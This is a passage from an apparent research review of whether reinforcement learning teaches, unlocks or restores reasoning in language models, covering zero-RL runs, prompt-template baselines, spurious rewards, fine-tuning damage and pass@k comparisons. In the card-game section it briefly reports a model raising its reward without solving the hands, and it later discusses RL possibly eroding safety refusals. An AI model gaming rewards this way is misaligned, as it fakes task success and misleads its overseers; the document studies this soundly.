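In Mistral 7B and Llama, more than half of the total gain came from the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and both models still scored 0% on the AIME after training. Mistral Small 24B, by contrast, improved by similar amounts on several harder tests and kept a clear lead over its base model when each had up to 128 attempts per problem.

Some of the early improvement had little to do with mathematics. Zeng and colleagues found that base models often failed to stop after answering and kept producing irrelevant text until they hit the length limit. Learning to stop can raise a model's score even if its reasoning does not improve.

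The training problems also had to suit the model. Mistral 7B did worse as the problems got harder, and on the hardest set its answers grew longer but its accuracy did not improve. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewarded answers, which fits how GRPO works. Rewarding strict formatting caused a similar failure in Llama, because it penalised correct answers in the wrong format.

Larger runs can improve the same base model more. Zeng and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, from 4.5% to 27.2%. DeepSeek's zero-RL run on that model reached 47.0%, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens.

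### Longer answers and self-correction

DeepSeek presented longer answers and self-correction as signs that the model had developed new ways of reasoning. During training, the number of reflective words such as "mistake" and "verify" in its answers rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after step 8,000. In one answer, an intermediate version of the model interrupted its algebra to write that this was an "aha moment".

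But the base model could already question and recheck its work. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found self-correction in a fair number of its answers, some containing "Aha" or "wait". RL made such passages more common. Liu and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-correction were no more accurate than those without it.

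Results differ between model families. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label reasoning behaviours in answers to OlympiadBench problems. In Mistral Small 24B, verification and backtracking rose during RL from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, both behaviours were common from the start and changed little, although accuracy improved. RL is more likely to have created these behaviours in Mistral than in Qwen, but they may have already been present in Mistral, too rare to show up in a small sample but frequent enough for RL to reinforce.

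Liu and colleagues also identified a reason why answers might lengthen without any improvement in reasoning. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length:

push on each token ∝ advantage / number of tokens in the answer

In the multiplication example, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. The formula divides this by the answer's length, so the penalty per token is 0.0029 for a 200-token answer but only 0.00029 for a 2,000-token one. This encourages the model to write longer answers when it is likely to be wrong. For correct answers, the division favours shorter ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. It made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same.

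This bias probably explains only part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. Liu and colleagues found that correct answers to the MATH questions averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Wrong answers grew from 1,039 characters to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should have shortened the correct ones. Zeng and colleagues used a version of GRPO that does not divide by each answer's own length, and answers still grew in nine of their ten models.

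### Prompts that hide a base model's ability

Measuring what RL adds requires a baseline score for the base model, and that score depends heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. These were four worked examples followed by the question, DeepSeek's template, Qwen's own chat template (which asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box), and the question alone. The table shows the base models' scores, in percent, and their scores after Liu and colleagues trained them with Dr. GRPO using the Qwen template.

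| Prompt | 1.5B model: MATH500 | 1.5B model: average | 7B model: MATH500 | 7B model: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| After RL | 74.2 | 42.1 | 80.0 | 51.4 |

The same 7-billion-parameter model scored anywhere from 0% to 69% on MATH500 depending on the prompt, with no change to its parameters. The apparent gain from RL therefore depends on which prompt is used for the baseline. RL raised the model's average by 24.9 points over its baseline with the Qwen template, but by only 13.2 points over its baseline with the bare question. The experimenters could have got almost half of the larger gain without RL, by deleting the template.

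The effect was even larger in another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately with each prompt. With suitable training questions, every run ended at an average score of about 40%. The run with the DeepSeek template started at 7.9%, so it gained about 32 points, but about 25 of those only brought the model back to the 33.1% it had scored on bare questions. They describe the template as destroying an ability that RL then reconstructs.

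This resembles restoration, but the prompt, rather than alignment training, had hidden the ability. It stayed in the model's parameters throughout, and a different prompt was enough to reveal it. An experimenter who tested the base model only with the DeepSeek template could easily mistake the recovery for a new ability.

Results from different sets of training questions support this reading. When Liu and colleagues used the Qwen template, training on GSM8K alone gave the best final result. Training on these grade-school problems nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests. GSM8K is unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics, so RL probably made it use methods it already knew. With the poorly matched DeepSeek template, the model levelled off at a lower score when trained on a narrow set of questions.

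The template probably did not hold DeepSeek-V3-Base back in the same way. Of the models Liu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a bare question rather than continue the text, and DeepSeek's template made it answer more often. Still, DeepSeek did not report the base model's AIME score with other prompts, so its best score could be higher than 15.6%.

### Random and wrong rewards

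If RL mostly makes a model use what it already knows, it might help even when the rewards carry no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports such gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The wrong-label and random rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo 2 models.

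Random rewards should cancel out on average, because a good answer is as likely to be rewarded as a bad one. *Spurious Rewards* traces the improvement to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the update stops pushing it up. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore favours tokens that are already likely, so random rewards strengthen the model's existing habits. In the paper's experiments without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

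Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code, and its answers are more accurate when it does. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with false rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 had no equally helpful habit for training to amplify. Liu and colleagues found that removing the Qwen template raised this model's MATH500 score by 18.4 points without any training. That increase is close to the gain from random rewards, which also makes the gain less surprising.

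Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which is that Qwen's training data included the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly despite being given only part of each question. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest for only 3.8% of the questions. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

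The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Qwen improved steadily on these when the rewards were correct, but not when they were random or wrong. This suggests that false rewards on MATH500 worked partly by helping the model retrieve memorised solutions. It also shows that correct rewards can improve Qwen's performance on problems it has not seen.

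The two explanations are compatible, since a preference for code and a memorised solution are both things the model had before RL. Neither involves alignment training. The experiments show that a rise in Qwen's MATH500 score is not, on its own, evidence that RL taught the model mathematics.

Ettinger and colleagues later used random rewards as a control in their zero-RL experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The model's training data is public, and they had tried to remove test questions from it. Random rewards did not improve the model's mathematics scores, but rewards for correct answers did. The Olmo runs are therefore better evidence of a real effect than Qwen runs with larger gains.

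### Baselines that are too low

Papers report different scores for the same base models, and a low baseline makes any training method look better. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the baselines in seven well-known RL papers with the scores that Qwen's developers and independent testers had published for the same models. It found that many of the papers had reported baselines that were far too low. In some cases, the model scored lower after RL than the starting model did when measured properly. The review covered RL on both base and instruction-tuned models.

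*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested many published models under the same conditions and found that most of the RL methods gave smaller improvements than their developers had reported. Changing only the random seed could move scores on small tests by several points. On the 30-problem AIME, a model with a true success rate of 20% has a standard error of about 7 points on a single run, so a rise from 20% to 27% could easily be due to chance.

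Zeng and colleagues' main results have a version of this problem. For most tests, they took the single most likely answer from each base model but a random sample from each trained model. Their AIME results averaged over 32 attempts sampled both models the same way, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved from 8.6% to 24.0%. But an unsuitable prompt can still make the baseline too low. Zeng and colleagues measured the base model at 63.6% on MATH500, while Liu and colleagues got 69.0% by giving it only the question. Using the higher figure would cut the gain from 16.6 points to 11.2.

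These corrections matter less for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its AIME gain of 62 points is larger than the biggest template effect on the average scores above, which was 38 points and came from a template very poorly suited to the model tested. Half of the gain would disappear only if a better prompt raised the base model's score to about 47%. R1-Zero also did well on an olympiad held after its pretraining data ended.

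### Instruction data in pretraining

A defender of the restoration view could object that these base models aren't really free of alignment training. Developers increasingly include instructions and worked reasoning in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on question-and-answer pairs written for chat models, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is why it performs best without a template. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions and check their own work. Even DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on some chatbot answers from the web.

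The objection is a good reason to doubt that zero-RL teaches reasoning from scratch. But RL can restore an ability only if the instruction data had weakened it, and the most direct experiment suggests that such data usually helps RL. Liu and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, and a published version of it with further pretraining on mathematical web text. They trained a copy of the published version on questions joined to their answers, then ran the same RL on all three versions with DeepSeek's template.

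| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With mathematical web text, then questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

Each round of extra pretraining raised the score that the model could reach with RL. The last row does show a small loss that RL could have restored, from 6.0% to 0.1%. The template probably caused this drop, since Qwen models trained on similar data also did badly with DeepSeek's template. Even if the question-and-answer data had damaged the model, recovering those 6 points would explain less than a third of the rise to 20.7%.

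Pretraining on worked answers is therefore better evidence for latent ability. It gives the model methods that RL can later make more reliable, which helps explain why Qwen gains so much from short runs. Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs, while the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run took about 198 hours on 512 more powerful GPUs.

### Gains that alignment training cannot explain

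A zero-RL run starts from a model with no alignment training, so none of its gain can come from restoring abilities lost in that training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 25 points on average. A poor baseline prompt accounts for about 12 of them, and the other 13 must come from latent or new ability, apart from any contribution from contamination. A better baseline prompt might also shrink DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62-point gain.

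The DeepSeek models also show that a model can reach high scores with little restoration of lost abilities. DeepSeek-R1 went through several rounds of SFT and RL and scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% without any SFT, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The DeepSeek-V3 assistant scored 39.2%, well above the 15.6% that DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored at the start of RL. DeepSeek trained the assistant partly on reasoning from an R1 model, so the assistant's score doesn't show what ordinary alignment training does, but it gives no sign of a large loss for RL to repair.

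Zero-RL can't show whether RL would repair a model that fine-tuning had damaged. Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning Mistral Small 24B on about 15,000 short mathematical solutions before running RL. The fine-tuned versions scored higher than the base model before RL, but lower than it once both had been trained with RL. Their final scores were lower after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100. They also did less checking and backtracking than the model trained with RL directly from the base. In this case, RL did not fully undo the effects of fine-tuning.

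## Restoring ability lost in supervised fine-tuning

RL did not fully undo the effects of fine-tuning on Mistral Small 24B, but researchers have reported a fuller recovery in other experiments. Jin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They tested two models throughout SFT and again after RL, which let them measure how much ability SFT had removed and how much of it RL restored.

### A card game with a changed rule

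The task was GeneralPoints, a text version of the 24-point card game. The model gets four cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar test.

Suppose the hand is a queen, a 2 and two 3s. Under the training rule the queen is worth 10, so 10 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 24 is correct. Under the changed rule the queen is worth 12, and a correct answer is 12 × 2 × 3 ÷ 3 = 24. A model that still counts the queen as 10 will get the hand wrong, however good its arithmetic is.

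Jin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train all the parameters of two base models, an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and Qwen2.5-7B, on the original rule. They saved checkpoints (copies of the model) during training, and SFT ended at checkpoint 1,100 for Llama and 800 for Qwen. They then ran RL with PPO, again on the original rule, so any improvement on the changed rule was a side effect.

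During SFT, accuracy on the original rule kept rising. Accuracy on the changed rule peaked early, at checkpoint 140 for Llama and 120 for Qwen, and then fell. RL raised it again but slightly lowered accuracy on the original rule.

| Model | Peak during SFT | End of SFT | After RL | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% | 75% |
| Qwen | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% | nearly 100% |

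The last column comes from this formula:

share recovered = (after RL − end of SFT) / (peak − end of SFT)

For Llama this is (15.38 − 8.97) / (17.52 − 8.97), or about 75%. The August 2025 paper instead reports a recovery of up to 85% for Llama and 99% for Qwen, without giving a formula. Dividing the score after RL by the peak gives similar but not identical figures, 88% and almost exactly 100%. That ratio would also overstate the recovery, because it includes ability the models never lost. Without any RL, Llama still had 51% of its peak score and Qwen had 87%.

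These percentages are based on small numbers of problems. They are consistent with a test of 234 hands, on which Llama lost 20 correct answers during SFT and regained 15, while Qwen lost six and regained six. Two tests of this size would often differ by six hands by chance, so Qwen's recovery is weak evidence, but Llama's loss is too large to dismiss as chance.

The peak is also the highest of many scores, so it is partly due to chance. A table in the September 2025 paper by Jin and colleagues gives Llama's accuracy at six checkpoints from 100 to 150. Accuracy ranges from 14.96% to 17.52% and averages 16.0%. If we use that average instead of the peak, RL recovered about 91% of the loss.

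The choice of peak also matters for the claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises, which Chu and colleagues made earlier in 2025 using the same game. Jin and colleagues reproduced RL's advantage over the model at the end of SFT, but pointed out that SFT had already damaged the model by then. On the card game, a navigation task and a matrix-calculation task, they always found an earlier SFT checkpoint that beat the RL model. They conclude that RL restores ability rather than creating it. But Llama's score after RL lies within the normal scatter of scores around the peak, so the card-game results can't show that RL always stays below the best SFT checkpoint.

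### What SFT had removed

Strictly, an ability is restored only if the base model showed it, but Jin and colleagues don't report how the untrained models did on the card game. At checkpoint 10, the earliest in their table, Llama solved no hands under the changed rule, and about 80% of its steps were in an illegal format. By checkpoint 50, format errors had almost disappeared and accuracy was 12.39%. Accuracy then rose to its peak, and Jin and colleagues attribute this later rise to better arithmetic.

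So the ability that RL restored had first appeared during SFT. The base model may already have had it, hidden by its failure to follow the format. Testing the base model with a few worked hands in the prompt could have checked this. Without such a test, the experiment shows only that RL can undo the effects of too much SFT, not that it returns a model to what it could do after pretraining.

The lost ability may also have had little to do with arithmetic. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, Llama became worse at reading face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but better at finding an equation once it had read them correctly. Accuracy rose for a while because the improvement in finding equations outweighed the decline in reading cards. If the misreading continued to get worse, it would explain at least part of the later fall in accuracy.

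*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. Its experiments used the same game but varied the value of face cards during SFT and stated each rule in the prompt. The models did much better on rules they had not seen and remained accurate on the familiar ones. When every training example uses one rule, the model can learn to ignore the part of the prompt that states it. On this account, RL restored Llama's ability to follow the rule in the prompt, and varied SFT data would have prevented much of the loss.

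With other kinds of SFT, models can recover lost ability without RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when models learn from long chains of thought, their scores on unfamiliar subjects first dip and then rise above the base model's, even when the training examples come from Countdown, another game about combining numbers to reach a target. A researcher who stopped training at the dip would conclude that SFT had done lasting harm. Jin and colleagues continued SFT for a long time and saw no such rebound, so the type of training data probably matters.

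The paper offers one reason why RL helped in its experiment. SFT trains the model towards the exact answer in its training data. If that answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4, SFT makes 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) less likely, although it is equally correct. RL uses a program that checks the equation and accepts both, so it doesn't push the model away from valid solutions.

A later revision of the September paper also compares scores on standard benchmarks at the best SFT checkpoint, at the end of SFT and after RL. Recovery on these benchmarks was uneven.

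| Model and benchmark | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPQA | 44% | 32% | 44% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 46% | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 73% | 66% | 66% |

Jin and colleagues take these results as further support for restoration. The GPQA scores fit that view, but on MMLU-Pro, RL brought back only one of the ten points that Llama had lost and none of the seven that Qwen had lost. If RL restored a general ability to reason, we would expect some recovery on both tests, since both contain many questions that need reasoning.

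### When RL could not repair the loss

To find the limits of the effect, Jin and colleagues started RL from a range of Llama's SFT checkpoints, from 0 to 1,600. RL improved accuracy on the changed rule only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Qwen also had an upper limit, at about checkpoint 800.

Jin and colleagues attribute both limits to the balance of rewards. Within the useful range, Llama solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the original rule, so PPO had plenty of successes and failures to compare. Starting PPO earlier gave it too few successes, and starting later gave it too few failures. They also suggest that long SFT makes the model's answers too uniform for RL to find alternatives.

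On this explanation, RL may fail to repair a heavily fine-tuned model because the training questions have become too easy to provide a useful signal, not because the model has permanently lost the ability. Harder hands under the same rule might produce the failures RL needs to learn from and extend the range in which it works.

The lower limit weakens the claim that RL can't create ability. The natural test of that claim is to start RL at the checkpoint with peak accuracy and see whether accuracy rises further. But Llama peaked at checkpoint 140, well before the range in which PPO worked. RL may have failed to improve the model from there because too few answers earned rewards, so we can't infer what it would do if more of them did.

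RL applied directly to the base model failed too. Training barely converged, and in some runs the reward rose while the success rate stayed low, which means the model was earning reward without solving the hands. Zeng and colleagues got large gains by applying RL directly to a Llama base model of similar size, using easier problems and no reward for format. The failure on the card game therefore seems to come from the task and the reward rules, and doesn't show that base models need SFT before RL.

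### Rotated directions in the weights

Jin and colleagues looked for the cause of the loss and recovery in the model's weight matrices, the grids of numbers by which it multiplies its internal signals. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix W into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

Vᵀ measures how much of the input lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Σ multiplies each amount by a number, the singular value for that direction. U then maps each result onto a new direction. The columns of V and U are the input and output directions, called singular vectors.

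The directions can change while the singular values stay the same. For example, suppose W triples the horizontal component of its input and leaves the vertical component unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and it turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 0). If we rotate the output directions by 90°, the singular values are still 3 and 1, but the same input now becomes (0, 3), which has the same length as before but points in a different direction.

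The singular values in Llama and Qwen hardly changed during SFT or RL. The differences were at most about 0.005 and had no clear pattern. When Jin and colleagues put the old singular values back into the trained models, performance stayed almost the same.

Restoring the pretrained model's singular vectors had a much larger effect. In the August paper, Jin and colleagues kept the singular values of the weights from the end of SFT but replaced the singular vectors with the pretrained model's. Doing this only for the directions with the largest 20% of singular values, or only for the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance on the changed rule. In the reverse test, they put the singular vectors from SFT into the model trained with RL, and accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6% for Llama and from 19.8% to 19.0% for Qwen.

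The September paper repeated the repair using a better reference point, the SFT checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the changed rule, since that was the ability the models had lost. In Llama, restoring that checkpoint's singular vectors in the first ten and last five layers helped most, while Qwen again changed little. Restoring them in many layers at once made both models much worse at the original rule.

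These edits show which layers matter most for the loss of ability, but they don't show that rotation is a separate cause of forgetting, because the experiment had almost no other kind of change to compare it with. SFT had hardly changed the singular values, so putting a matrix's old singular vectors back almost restores the old matrix. This nearly cancels SFT in the chosen layers, and we would expect some of the earlier behaviour to return whatever the mechanism was.

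An appendix to the August paper gives another reason for caution. If two matrices act one after the other, a rotation in the first can cancel an opposite rotation in the second:

(R⁻¹W₂)(W₁R) ≈ W₂W₁, for the small rotations R that the appendix considers

Jin and colleagues use this argument to explain why training tends to rotate directions instead of changing singular values. But if some rotations leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged, the amount of rotation isn't enough on its own to measure how much ability the model has lost.

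They also measured the angles between the directions in the untrained and trained models. The angles ran from about 25–30° up to 90°, and the curves for SFT and RL lay on top of each other, so this measurement can't distinguish damage from repair. It may not measure the effect of training at all. Take two unrelated random sets of k directions in n dimensions, where both numbers are large and k is at most half of n. The smallest angle θ between the spaces they span is given approximately by

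cos²θ = 4(k/n)(1 − k/n)

One of the Llama matrices has 1,024 directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the smallest angle between it and an unrelated matrix of the same size would be 30°. For a wider one, with 4,096 directions in 14,336 dimensions, the smallest angle would be 25°. In both cases the largest angle would be close to 90°. The published curves therefore look much like those of unrelated matrices, which would be surprising for a model before and after light fine-tuning.

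Another measurement counts against the idea that RL reverses the changes made during SFT. Jin and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on 600 prompts and found that they were slightly further from those at the peak checkpoint after RL than at the end of SFT. RL apparently brought the score back by moving the model to a different state.

The directions with large singular values may still be worth protecting. When Jin and colleagues penalised changes to the top 512 during SFT, accuracy on the changed rule was nearly always higher than with ordinary SFT, and accuracy on the original rule was similar. This prevented some of the loss without any RL. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such a penalty could work. If training changes the weights by Δ, the loss on an old task changes by approximately

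g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. A model that already does well on the old task is near a minimum, so g is close to zero and the curvature term decides how much it forgets. The leading singular directions overlap strongly with the directions of high curvature, where even a small change does a lot of harm. *Least but not Last* (2026) found that fine-tuning the components with the largest or smallest singular values damages a pretrained model more than fine-tuning those in between, so the leading directions may not be the only sensitive ones.

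### Fine-tuning on wrong reasoning

The card-game models learned correct answers to a narrow task. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested a harsher kind of fine-tuning by deliberately teaching a model bad mathematics. They used OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model from the Allen Institute for AI, and grade-school problems from GSM8K.

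To make the errors realistic, Misra and colleagues collected 601 wrong answers from a short RL run and sorted them into six types, such as arithmetic mistakes, invented numbers and missing steps. A program then inserted one type of error into the first or last equation of a correct GSM8K solution and carried the wrong number through to the end. Depending on the dataset, the corrupted examples had errors in only the working, only the final answer, or both. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples. The combinations gave 360 corrupted datasets, plus one clean one.

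They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset, then ran GRPO on the original GSM8K questions, rewarding correct answers. The scores below are pass@2 on 1,319 test problems.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight wrong three-line sums | — | 69.30% |
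| None | — | 35.00% |

At every level of corruption, the average after GRPO was within half a point of the result from clean data. After SFT, the worst dataset left the model 43.57 points below the clean version, with a pass@2 of 0.04%. After GRPO, no dataset left it more than 1.83 points below. A pass@2 of 0.04% means roughly one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. Even at that rate, a GRPO run with eight answers per step for 40,000 steps would produce about 64 successes, and GRPO reinforces rare successes strongly.

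A model could score near zero while still reasoning correctly, because the grader checked only the final answer. On average, correct working followed by a wrong answer lowered scores more than incorrect working did. If a model failed only in this way, RL would just have to teach it to copy its result to the answer line.

The final scores are also too high for restoration alone to explain. Before any fine-tuning, OLMo-2-1B solved 21.99% of the problems on one attempt. A second attempt can at most double that share, so its pass@2 was at most 43.98%. After corrupted SFT and GRPO, the model's pass@2 was about 60%, at least 16 points higher than the base model's on this test.

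SFT may instead have set the format and RL then taught the task, which would explain the results at least as well. GRPO trained the model on the same kind of problem as the test, whereas in the card game RL never rewarded the changed rule. GRPO could therefore have brought any starting model that produced gradable answers to 60%, whether or not SFT had removed any ability.

The eight three-line examples are the best evidence for this account. In one example of this type, the question is 655 + 115 and the working gives 26. Such sums can't teach a model to solve word problems, only where to put its working and its answer, yet the final score was nearly twice as high as with GRPO alone. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT supplies the form of reasoning and RL the function.

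The size of the benefit is less certain. Training on eight correct sums led to a final score of only 60.93%, about eight points lower than training on eight wrong ones. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better training data, so results from such tiny datasets probably vary from run to run. Most of the larger sets of sums, with up to 256 examples, did better than all 361 GSM8K datasets.

The grader also required an exact answer format, which may have lowered the scores of the base model and the model trained with GRPO alone. The GRPO-only model solved 80.1% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each, and the models that had SFT first were less than ten points ahead. So the GRPO-only model could already solve most of the problems in the required format, but not reliably. SFT on the sums mainly made correct answers more frequent, as we would expect if the ability was latent.

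Misra and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's score after SFT and its score after GRPO, partly because the scores after GRPO were nearly all the same. The result still shows that a low score after SFT was a poor guide to what RL could achieve.

RL did not fully repair the model. Misra and colleagues continued GRPO until performance stopped improving, but even the copy fine-tuned on correct GSM8K solutions finished about nine points below the best copies fine-tuned on simple sums. They suspect that long training on one style of solution narrows what the model tries during RL. Zeng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Mistral runs. Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one easy benchmark, so the gap may differ for other models and benchmarks.

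### From task training to safety fine-tuning

Neither group tested whether RL can restore reasoning lost in safety fine-tuning, but there are reasons to think it could. Huang and colleagues' refusal training, like the card-game SFT, updated every parameter on narrow data with nearly fixed outputs. Their damaged model still solved 48.8% of MATH500 problems, so RLVR on similar problems would have had plenty of correct and incorrect answers to learn from. If the only problem was that the model's reasoning had become too short, rewarding correct answers would favour longer reasoning again. GRPO also helped OLMo-2-1B recover from far lower scores.

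In the card game and on GSM8K, SFT and RL trained the model on the same task. Safety training differs because rewards for correct mathematics do not maintain refusals, so RL might restore the reasoning by undoing the safety training. De la Fuente and Conmy saw a similar trade-off with SFT, when later training on a model's own answers restored its science score but weakened the behaviour they had taught it.

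*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RLVR improved reasoning without making models less safe, and gives a theoretical argument that this should hold under plausible assumptions. That would remove one objection to running RLVR after safety fine-tuning. But the paper doesn't establish whether RLVR restored any reasoning ability lost in safety fine-tuning.

Another finding could support either answer. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that RL preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT did when both reached similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task from those of the starting model. RL tends to find a solution close to the starting model, while SFT can end up far from it.

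This helps if RL starts from an undamaged model. If safety fine-tuning has damaged the model, the same tendency would keep it close to that damaged state, and RL might improve the rewarded task while leaving other losses in place. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, MMLU-Pro scores hardly moved during RL, which is consistent with this. A direct test would run the same RLVR on copies of a model from before and after safety fine-tuning, and measure refusals as well as reasoning on subjects the rewards did not cover.

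## Whether the base model can already solve the same problems

Researchers compare a model's pass@k before and after RL, using a large k, to tell latent ability from new ability. Yue and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, and much of the later dispute is about what their result means. Testing a model before and after safety fine-tuning could show whether RL restores lost reasoning.

### The crossing curves

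For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested models that other groups had already trained. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the versions Zeng and colleagues had made by zero-RL. They also tested Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a stronger zero-RL model built on Qwen2.5-32B. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to the AIME 2024. Each model had 128 attempts per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the AIME.

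Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. The template experiments showed that such a prompt can hide much of a base model's ability. Any such effect here would have put the base model at a disadvantage, so the choice of prompt can't explain why it did well.

The RL models scored higher on a single attempt, but the base models' scores rose faster with more attempts and overtook them. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level mathematics and science problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B led its RL version by about 9 points, or some 24 problems. Minerva answers often have a complicated form, so lucky guesses are less likely than on the AIME. Even DAPO-Qwen-32B and Liu and colleagues' model, which started with leads of up to nearly 30 points on the AIME, eventually fell behind.

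The base model also solved nearly all the problems that the RL model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues found similar results for programming and for mathematics with images, where the RL models they tested started from instruction-tuned or otherwise fine-tuned models. On one range of problems in a programming test, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including only one that the starting model missed.

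These are the only runs in the study that could have restored abilities lost in alignment training, because the mathematics runs began from base models. If alignment training had left the model unable to solve some problems and RL had restored that ability, the RL model should have scored higher than its starting model at large k, but it did not. RL could still have led the model to use a weakened skill often again, which would mainly raise scores at small k. Yue and colleagues didn't test the base models from before alignment training, so their data can't show whether that happened.

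They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
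| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

Most of the improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. On MATH500, pass@256 rose above the base model's before falling below it. Models trained with five other RL algorithms ended slightly above the base model on that test. RL therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and its effect depends partly on the amount of training.

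The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025. In their talk there, Yue and colleagues said that a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model close to the frontier in mid-2025, gave the same result. They also worded the main claim more cautiously, saying that current RLVR rarely extends what a model can solve.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before RL, the model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

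| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, so the old model scores close to the maximum. The new model is almost three times as accurate on one attempt, but it can solve only A no matter how many attempts it gets, and the old model overtakes it at the eighth attempt.

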